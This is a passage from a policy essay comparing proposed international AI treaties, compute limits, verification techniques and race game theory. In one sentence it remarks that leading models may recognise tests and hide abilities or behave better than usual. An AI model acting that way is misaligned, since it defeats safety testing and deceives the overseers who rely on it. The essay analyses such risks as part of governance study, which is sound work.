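Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training limits but would be governed differently. Every member would have one vote at a yearly conference, and a council of fifteen would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority of this council could lower a training limit. This arrangement is fairer to smaller countries, but it is hard to imagine the United States or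 China letting other countries outvote it on such a question. Developers would also find it a little easier to get permission, since a request would count as approved after thirty days without a reply from the agency, unless the agency had asked for more time.

Under the MIRI agreement, a country that suspected another of cheating would notify it and the Council. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. But because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The procedure would therefore work mainly against countries with far less advanced AI. To restrain each other, the two leading powers would have to rely on their own intelligence services and the draft's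 provisions for using force.

A member could leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than anything they could readily find in past treaties. The requirement would probably work on a small country that had changed its mind about membership, but a great power that left to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

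### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to centralise chips and track researchers.

The authors answer the last point by saying that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This fear is reasonable, but it depends on the superintelligence obeying, which the authors think is unlikely. Their stronger argument is that some risk of government abuse is better than a large risk of extinction.

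They also admit the agreement could fail. A member might run a secret project, or a country outside it might catch up. Because the chips would still exist, a government that openly broke the rules could move quickly. The scheme also assumes that advanced AI needs a lot of compute, and a new method that needed far less would undermine it.

Someone could accept a pause of a few years without accepting the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want to be ready for. On the extreme assumption that stronger AI could prevent every death, a twenty-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay lost. A five-year pause, which Scher and colleagues think might also reduce the risk substantially, would have to lower it by less than 4 points. Counting future generations or making more realistic assumptions about medicine would favour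 a longer halt.

### Other designs

Other proposals would forbid much less, or would forbid different things.

| Design | What it forbids | Who decides | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap | Building, owning or using a model above 10^24 FLOP | Member states, and later an agency | Smaller models, with safety rules above 10^21 FLOP |
| International agency and chip agreement | Exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that break the agency's standards | National regulators, under the agency's standards | Frontier AI that passes safety checks |
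| Joint laboratory | Training above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission | Member governments, with 52 per cent of the votes for the United States | Smaller training runs, and the project's own work |
| Conditional treaty | Continuing to develop a model that testers find too dangerous | Government safety institutes | Everything the testers accept |
| Warning only | Starting a very large training run without notice | Each country for itself | All training, after notice |

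*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the same upper limit as MIRI but applied it to possessing and using models as well as training them. Taken literally, this would have made it illegal to use GPT-4. The draft would also ban human-level AI regardless of compute, and defines it as AI that matches human performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Today's leading models arguably meet that definition.

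Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. Members would have to report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, but would promise only to negotiate in good faith about an agency to enforce the rules. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise to negotiate disarmament, and the nuclear powers that joined it still have nuclear weapons.

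In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) assumes that frontier AI development should continue under supervision. National regulators would make companies report training runs above about 10^26 FLOP, protect their models' weights from theft and share the results of safety tests. In time, companies might need permission before training or releasing a model. An international agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that companies and data centres followed them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also help countries use the technology.

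Belfield contrasts this with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would inspect national regulators instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency does. Governments would find that less intrusive, but a regulator that wanted to protect its own country's companies could hide a lot from visiting inspectors.

A "Secure Chips Agreement" would back up Belfield's proposed agency. Its model is the clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, because only about one chip in 400,000 is a high-end AI chip, by Belfield's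 estimate.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency could harmonise rules among friendly countries and make it harder for China to get chips, but it would not restrain a Chinese laboratory that had enough chips of its own. It also could not force a member to comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects any such agency to have this weakness, as the nuclear agency does.

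A joint laboratory would bring the most dangerous work into one place instead of stopping it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

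The project's training runs might be three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt, so it would speed up AI development. Forethought accepts this because a large lead would let the project slow down at critical moments. To stop the United States from seizing control, the founding members would all have switches that could shut down the data centres, and unlocking the model's weights would require two-thirds of the members.

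The voting rules protect the other members less well. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, while major ones would need two-thirds. Forethought's list of major decisions includes releasing a model and amending the treaty but not changing the 10^27 limit, so as written, the proposal would apparently let the United States raise or lower that limit alone.

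Forethought models its proposed AGI treaty on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements and got permanent ones in 1973, and the AGI treaty would also leave permanent arrangements for later. However, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* records that Intelsat was already competing with national satellite systems in the 1970s and became a private company in 2001. That competition was harmless, but a rival AGI project would destroy the lead that is supposed to make the treaty's project safe.

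Other plans for a joint laboratory would give it a monopoly above a much lower compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one that would reserve everything above 10^24 FLOP for the laboratory. Another, by Tolga Bilge, would start the monopoly at 10^23 FLOP and forbid even the laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international laboratory no exemption, which seems wise because its staff could lose control of a model just as a company's could.

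MIRI's plan includes a warning-only deal between the United States and China as a step towards the full agreement. Each country would tell the other before training or releasing a model above an agreed size. Once a year, they would also exchange confidential information about their most important systems, including what each system could do and where its data centres were, but not weights or algorithms. Neither country could veto the other's plans.

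There is a good precedent for giving notice of training runs. Since 1988, an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said it would keep to this even when it suspended New START in 2023. Notice of training runs would make surprises less likely and give future inspectors some data to start from. It would not stop a reckless company, though, and a government that learned of a rival's enormous training run might respond by starting a larger one.

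### How a compute limit ages

Most of these designs use training compute to decide which models they cover. Scholefield and colleagues say compute suits this purpose because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and regulators can count the operations. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. But there is no agreement about how much compute is dangerous. Miotti's safety rules start at 10^21 FLOP, while Forethought's permission requirement starts at 10^27, a million times higher.

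A treaty also needs to define carefully how to count the operations used in training. Miotti's draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its training counts. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting in two ways and using the higher total. It also counts later stages of training, such as learning by trial and error, which some proposals leave out.

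The bigger problem is that any fixed limit weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.2 × 10^24. After eight years it would take about 1.5 × 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in eleven days.

This has already happened to the MIRI limit. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues used as a reference point, came out in December 2024. After two years of progress at that rate, a developer could match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would permit with approval. The same arithmetic explains why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take more than seventeen years instead of about four.

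A treaty therefore needs a way to keep lowering its limit. Under Miotti's draft, members would review the limit at least once a year in Geneva, but the draft does not specify how they would vote. After a year, the limit would already be three times too high. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the limit within about 20 per cent of where it should be. Scholefield and colleagues would let government safety institutes set the limit. That should be quicker than diplomacy, although China had no single official institute when they wrote.

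Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it always covers just the few largest models. This keeps the burden on industry small. But the rules would no longer cover a model as capable as today's best once it became cheap to train, just when many more people could build one.

Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China can veto lowering the limit, which then weakens as better training methods let developers do more within it. It would be safer to lower the limit automatically every year unless both governments agreed not to. The Montreal Protocol similarly set deadlines for countries to stop making harmful chemicals.

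Governments will also want to know when they can relax the rules. Finke considers an agreement that raises the cap once members meet a set condition. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including a years-long record of solving safety problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, but negotiators would need to settle them early, because a government tired of the treaty could otherwise insist that a vague condition had been met.

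### Limits based on what a model can do

A rule about dangerous abilities would not go out of date in this way. A ban on models that can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus would apply whether training one took 10^26 FLOP or 10^22.

Scholefield and colleagues combine both kinds of rule in what they call a conditional treaty. Public testers would examine models above a compute threshold at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a related scheme in 2023. If one company's model showed a dangerous ability, other developers would also pause related work, so that none of them gained from a rival's bad result.

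A treaty whose limits apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability may be the easiest kind of binding treaty to sign. Governments that share Yann LeCun's doubts can expect the limits never to apply, and those that share Hinton's fears get a commitment that the limits will apply if the danger appears. The treaty would be harder to apply than to sign, because a country whose model has just shown a frightening new ability is probably in the lead and will have a strong reason to dispute the test.

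The tests are also easy to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, since a model that answers biology questions well may be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training get further with the model's help. Such a trial could take months, by which time the company might have a newer model.

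Righetti also argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This holds only if the model is trying to succeed. Leading models now often recognise that they are being tested, and a model that does could hide an ability or behave better than in ordinary use. A treaty that relied on the test result would then fail to restrict a dangerous model.

Testing can itself be dangerous, because the ability already exists by the time anyone measures it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a test. A treaty could require tests to be strictly isolated and to start while a model is still small, but abilities sometimes appear only later in training.

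Scholefield and colleagues report another approach, proposed by Miotti and Akash Wasil. Like Bengio, they want developers to prove that a model is safe, so an unreliable test would count against the developer. But as with Bengio's licences, a strict regulator would for now have to refuse every powerful model, which would turn the conditional treaty into a ban.

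## Could anyone check that the rules were being kept?

A treaty that limits training, or stops it when a model fails a test, works only if governments can check what other countries are doing with their chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks: confirming that declared data centres do only what their owners report, and making sure that nobody is hiding a large stock of chips, as Iraq hid part of its nuclear programme.

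Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Rivals would be unlikely to accept an AI treaty without verification, since each would fear that the other was secretly getting ahead.

| What inspectors would examine | What it reveals | What it misses | State of the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many new chips exist and who bought them | Chips sold earlier, and what any chip is doing | Usable now if the factories cooperate |
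| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Which building it is in, and chips without the feature | In early commercial use |
| Satellite pictures and electricity use | Large data centres | Small sites, and what a data centre computes | In use now |
| Power meters in data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Which model it is | Prototype |
| Devices on network cables | Fingerprints of the data going in and out | Work whose results stay inside | Proposed |
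| Records kept by chips and developers | How somebody trained a particular model | Chips outside the system | Prototype, on small models |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Possibly any of the above | Hard to know, and hard to prove to others | In use now |

### How large a run can anyone see?

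Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, using chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips draw about 45 megawatts.

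| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts |

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares one H100's power use with an average home's. The largest run in the table therefore uses as much electricity as a sizeable town, and the smallest uses about as much as a couple of electric ovens.

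Satellites can find large data centres fairly easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but differences in cooling equipment are a physical reason to expect this result. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size, whereas a one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

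Ten megawatts would power about 7,000 of the chips in the example, enough for a run of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Governments could therefore partly police a limit well above that level from outside a country, without its permission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets a far lower limit, 10^24 FLOP, and to enforce it governments would have to track chips and send inspectors into the country.

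Better algorithms will make verification harder. If they keep improving at the present rate, a model that takes 45 megawatts to train today will take about half a megawatt in four years, so a limit lowered to keep pace would soon fall below what satellites can detect.

Finding a data centre also does not show what it computes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and there must be more by now. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories use electricity as steadily as data centres do, so electricity use alone would prove little.

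### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Tracking is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory they need. Scher guesses that about three factories make the central component of nearly every AI chip, so inspectors could count what leaves them. But China is building its own chip industry, and foreigners could count its output only with the Chinese government's consent.

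Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI, a group that collects data on the industry, has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify most of the other owners but leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as those in the example could carry out about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. The unaccounted-for chips probably have many owners, so a million is an upper limit on what one secret project could have.

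Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones and relied on public information. A treaty could require owners to declare the rest. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin at once with simple methods, counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

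Some chips can now report their own location. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away by cable. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

The industry's position on chip tracking changed quickly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called it "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to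 use its tracking tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The tool so far covers only 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of the world total, and Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which building it is in. The results are for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). China would be unlikely to accept them as evidence about American chips.

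*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location signals backed by physical inspections would be affordable and produce useful leads, but have significant shortcomings. CSET says chips are indisputably reaching China and other countries in breach of American export rules, though nobody knows how many. An AI treaty would face that smuggling problem from the start, although it would be easier to solve if China helped.

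### Telling training from other work

Inspectors at a data centre would need to know whether its chips were training a new model, which a treaty might forbid, or running an existing one, which it might allow. Electricity use can help them tell. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular when chips answer users' questions.

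Researchers have begun to test whether they can tell when a chip is being used to train AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor on the power cables of one Nvidia chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 per cent using measurements that chips already take of themselves, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases, in which they had disguised the training. A chip's owner might also falsify its readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a February 2026 paper, warns that current commercial chips have no trustworthy way of monitoring their own use.

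Kimpson (2026) took a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded one chip's electric current during permitted work, then flagged any unfamiliar pattern as suspicious. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If inspectors monitored 32,000 chips separately and that rate held, they would get about 87,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on the first recordings being complete and honest. With a faulty set of recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could find some of these faults, but not all, by running training themselves and checking whether the alarm went off.

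A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install and to protect from the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that took at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked well, and a full day of readings still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs it was used on. In small experiments, this method raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

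Those figures are encouraging because a cheat would need many more chips and would still probably get caught. But no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate over a day was one in a thousand, so a thousand large data centres would produce about one false alarm a day, or roughly 365 a year. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to handle about a hundred unexplained tremors a year.

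For data centres meant only to run existing models, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group could send out enough data to answer questions in text, but too little to work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit could stop working if developers found ways to train with much less communication between groups.

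### Checking a model's history

A power meter can show that somebody is training a model but not whether the finished model obeys the treaty. For that, inspectors need reliable records of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such records without handing over the model:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them.
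2. The developer stores the copies, along with a complete record of the training data and settings.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The two sides then securely re-run parts of the training to see whether it does.

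Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a false record that led to exactly the right weights. An inspector would also need only one chip from a forbidden run to expose it, so big runs are much easier to catch. He calculated that checking 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP, while catching one of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would take nearly 3,000 checks.

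Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check compliance worldwide with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips and 1,000 checks per inspector each year. With today's 20 million chips and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 4,600 inspectors. At $200,000 each, they would cost a little under a billion dollars a year, which is very little compared with what companies spend on data centres.

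Shavit acknowledged several gaps in the proposal. Many older chips lacked the security features it needed. The scheme could not detect small training runs or stop anyone copying a finished model. An honest developer's record might also fail the check, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and these differences build up when the training is re-run.

Gensyn (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, has since solved the rounding problem for one small language model by fixing the order of every calculation, so that anyone can repeat any step of the training on different hardware and get exactly the same numbers. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, used a less demanding method. They recorded quick fingerprints of how a model behaved during training and re-ran only occasional pieces, which added little work for the developer. They tested this on models with between 100 million and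 2 billion weights. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, but this work is progress on a problem that was open in 2023.

How to protect secrets during an audit is less settled. *ReplayAudit*, a November 2026 paper, describes a working method for auditing a company that adapts a model for a client, but the auditor still has to see some of the weights and data. In principle, a developer could avoid this by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *OVIG*, a June 2026 paper, says these proofs still require too much computation and are too awkward for routine use on large models. For now, the best alternative is probably a small computing centre, guarded by both governments, where officials re-run the training and release only the verdict. Baker and colleagues list such centres among the things that still need to be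 built.

### Chips and cables that neither side has to trust

Chips could also produce some of the evidence automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia builds secret keys into the H100 during manufacture, which the chip can use to sign a statement about the software it is running. Inspectors could use the same feature to confirm that the model a company submitted for safety tests was the one it later released. But the paper concludes that this use needs more research. The present features are designed to protect a customer's data in someone else's data centre. Under a treaty, they would have to work in a building controlled by a government that might want to break them.

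China might also suspect that an American chip contained hidden functions, and the United States would suspect the same of Chinese ones. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this problem with a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It takes a hash of all the data passing through, and the operator keeps the data. An inspector can later pick a hash and require the operator to show, inside a secure centre, that declared work produced the matching data.

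The operator can see everything the device sends to the inspector, because a simple piece of glass splits the light in the cable and gives each side a copy, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. Random checks are also efficient. If an operator falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of forbidden training out of the building, not to detect the training directly. It would therefore help less against a government willing to use the model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built the device. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months, so governments have little excuse not to test whether it works.

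Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them: security features in chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, together they would catch seven out of eight. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that could silence its engineers could probably also interfere with access to its data centres. Inspectors could fit sensors and network devices to some of the chips already in use, instead of waiting for companies to replace those chips.

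### What staff and intelligence agencies could add

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could expose things that no meter would detect. Scher admits that a ban on AI research would be hard to verify, because a researcher can have a useful idea without using many chips. Inspectors could ask researchers what they had been working on and compare the answers.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows both the value of insiders and how long a government can keep them quiet. It employed tens of thousands of people and had been running for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale. American AI researchers change jobs often and talk to journalists, so a large secret project in California would probably leak much sooner, though one in a closed military town might not. Inspections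 that depended mainly on leaks would be stricter on open countries, which is a fair reason for democracies to want physical checks as well.

Intelligence agencies can look for anything, and they do not need the other country's permission. But governments often cannot publish their evidence without revealing how they got it, and the evidence can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons programmes that no longer existed. An accusation about a secret data centre would be more convincing if inspectors had the right to visit it.

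### Why proof exposes secrets

States might reject even a perfect set of instruments. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note that arms control is the exception when countries compete over weapons, and that states are often reluctant to accept monitoring. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A country has to allow enough access to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the same access may show an enemy where to attack. If the access needed for proof would leave the country dangerously exposed, the two sides cannot reach a deal that both accept.

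How hard it is to check compliance depends on the technology. Daley describes how Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are big, stay in one place and have no other purpose, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, so an inspector has to go inside to find out which, and may see valuable commercial secrets. AI data centres resemble both. They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

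To confirm that a training run was under the limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the company had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers would also show how quickly the country could start a large military project and which parts of its network were unreliable.

Daley argues that improving one part of an AI verification system can make another part worse. Better analysis helps inspectors find a forbidden run, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected country fears this and shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which frightens the inspected country more. AI speeds up this cycle by improving the analysis, and it will keep improving, so governments have to consider what a rival could learn from today's data with the tools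 of ten years from now.

This account of how talks could fail is convincing, but some inventions reduce both problems at once. An inspector who receives hashes from a cable gets far more evidence than one who walks through the building, and learns much less about the company. Daley wants all official monitoring to have this property, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to confirm what was collected, and the equipment should separate the answer to the inspectors' question from everything else. He considers it unproven that this can work against a government determined to spy.

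Nuclear scientists have tried something similar. Around 2000, American, Russian and international specialists developed equipment that could measure plutonium from a weapon behind a screen and show inspectors only a green or red light. The technique was promising, but governments never adopted it for a treaty.

### How much certainty is enough?

Some critics think the effort is misguided. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. That is true of finished models, but the chips needed to train the largest ones are easier to count and cap. A limit on large training runs would not address many dangers, including small models and the misuse of existing ones, but it would cover the training that Bengio and Hinton worry about most.

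The people who have studied verification most closely are cautiously hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says verification "may be workable". Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed one very soon, because giving inspectors generous access can make up for technology that does not exist yet. Most of the technical methods in their study still needed years of research. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, warning that countries could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

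Scher and Thiergart's answer relies on generous access for inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse. The technology could reduce the access that inspectors need. An agreement made this year would require many more people inside data centres than one made in five years, so fewer governments would accept it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that the rules could be enforced at known data centres, because inspectors could have the power cut off if they could not establish what the chips were doing. They are much less confident about hidden data centres, and cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operator is actively concealing it. The upper end of that range is enough for a training run well above 10^26 FLOP. Their estimate uses only public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

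Panda and McKeon recommend asking whether a violation big enough to matter would probably be detected in time to respond, rather than planning for the worst case. Timing is especially important for AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run a month after it ends, the developer may already have copied the weights, so checks during training are more useful than a very thorough audit afterwards.

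Panda and McKeon also warn that definitions are tedious but essential. An AI treaty would have to settle, for instance, whether two shorter runs on the same model count as one, and whether a chip under repair belongs in the inventory. Negotiators who left such points vague would have to argue about them later, when one side already suspected the other of cheating.

They propose regular exchanges between verification experts, and Daley wants countries to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists began doing this for nuclear tests in 1976, and governments built much of its work into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Because that took two decades, Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately, to establish what each method detects, what sensitive information it reveals and how quickly it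 gives a warning.

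## Why would rival states sign, and what would hold them to it?

With reliable inspections, a government could find out whether its rival was cheating. But both governments would still need a reason to prefer a treaty to a race, and whether they have one depends on what each expects to happen if they race.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. In this illustration, if both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gets far ahead and each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither races than if both do.

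Now suppose that racing, by one country or both, has a probability p of ending in a disaster such as loss of control, which gives both countries −10 instead. A lone racer can expect 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p. This is less than the 3 it would get if both held back when p is above 1/14, about 7 per cent. Above that level, a country does better to hold back if the other is holding back. But if the other country is already racing, joining in gives 1 − 11p and holding back gives −10p. Joining is better at any p below 100 per cent, because a country that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and also falls behind.

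When p is above 7 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If q is the chance that the rival will race, holding back is better when q is below (14p − 1)/13p.

| Chance of disaster | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Payoff from holding back alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival cheats is below |
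|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never hold back |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.45 | −0.5 | Never hold back |
| 8% | 2.88 | 0.12 | −0.8 | 12% |
| 15% | 1.9 | −0.65 | −1.5 | 56% |
| 20% | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2 | 69% |

If a government puts the risk from racing at 15 per cent, it should hold back even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to cheat than not. If it puts the risk at 8 per cent, it should hold back only if it is almost 90 per cent sure that its rival will too. A government that thinks racing is very dangerous can therefore accept much weaker inspections than one that thinks racing is only fairly dangerous.

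Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the general argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reached a similar result by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They lowered the payoffs for a mutual race, because of its dangers, and for racing alone, because the winner's lead might not be decisive. They raised the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own. They chose these numbers to express their judgements, so their table illustrates their case without proving it. The same is true of the table above.

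The assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one matters a lot. If each racer instead ran a separate 15 per cent risk, the total risk with two would be about 28 per cent. A country whose rival is racing would then expect −1.5 from holding back and about −2.1 from racing too, so it should hold back whatever its rival did.

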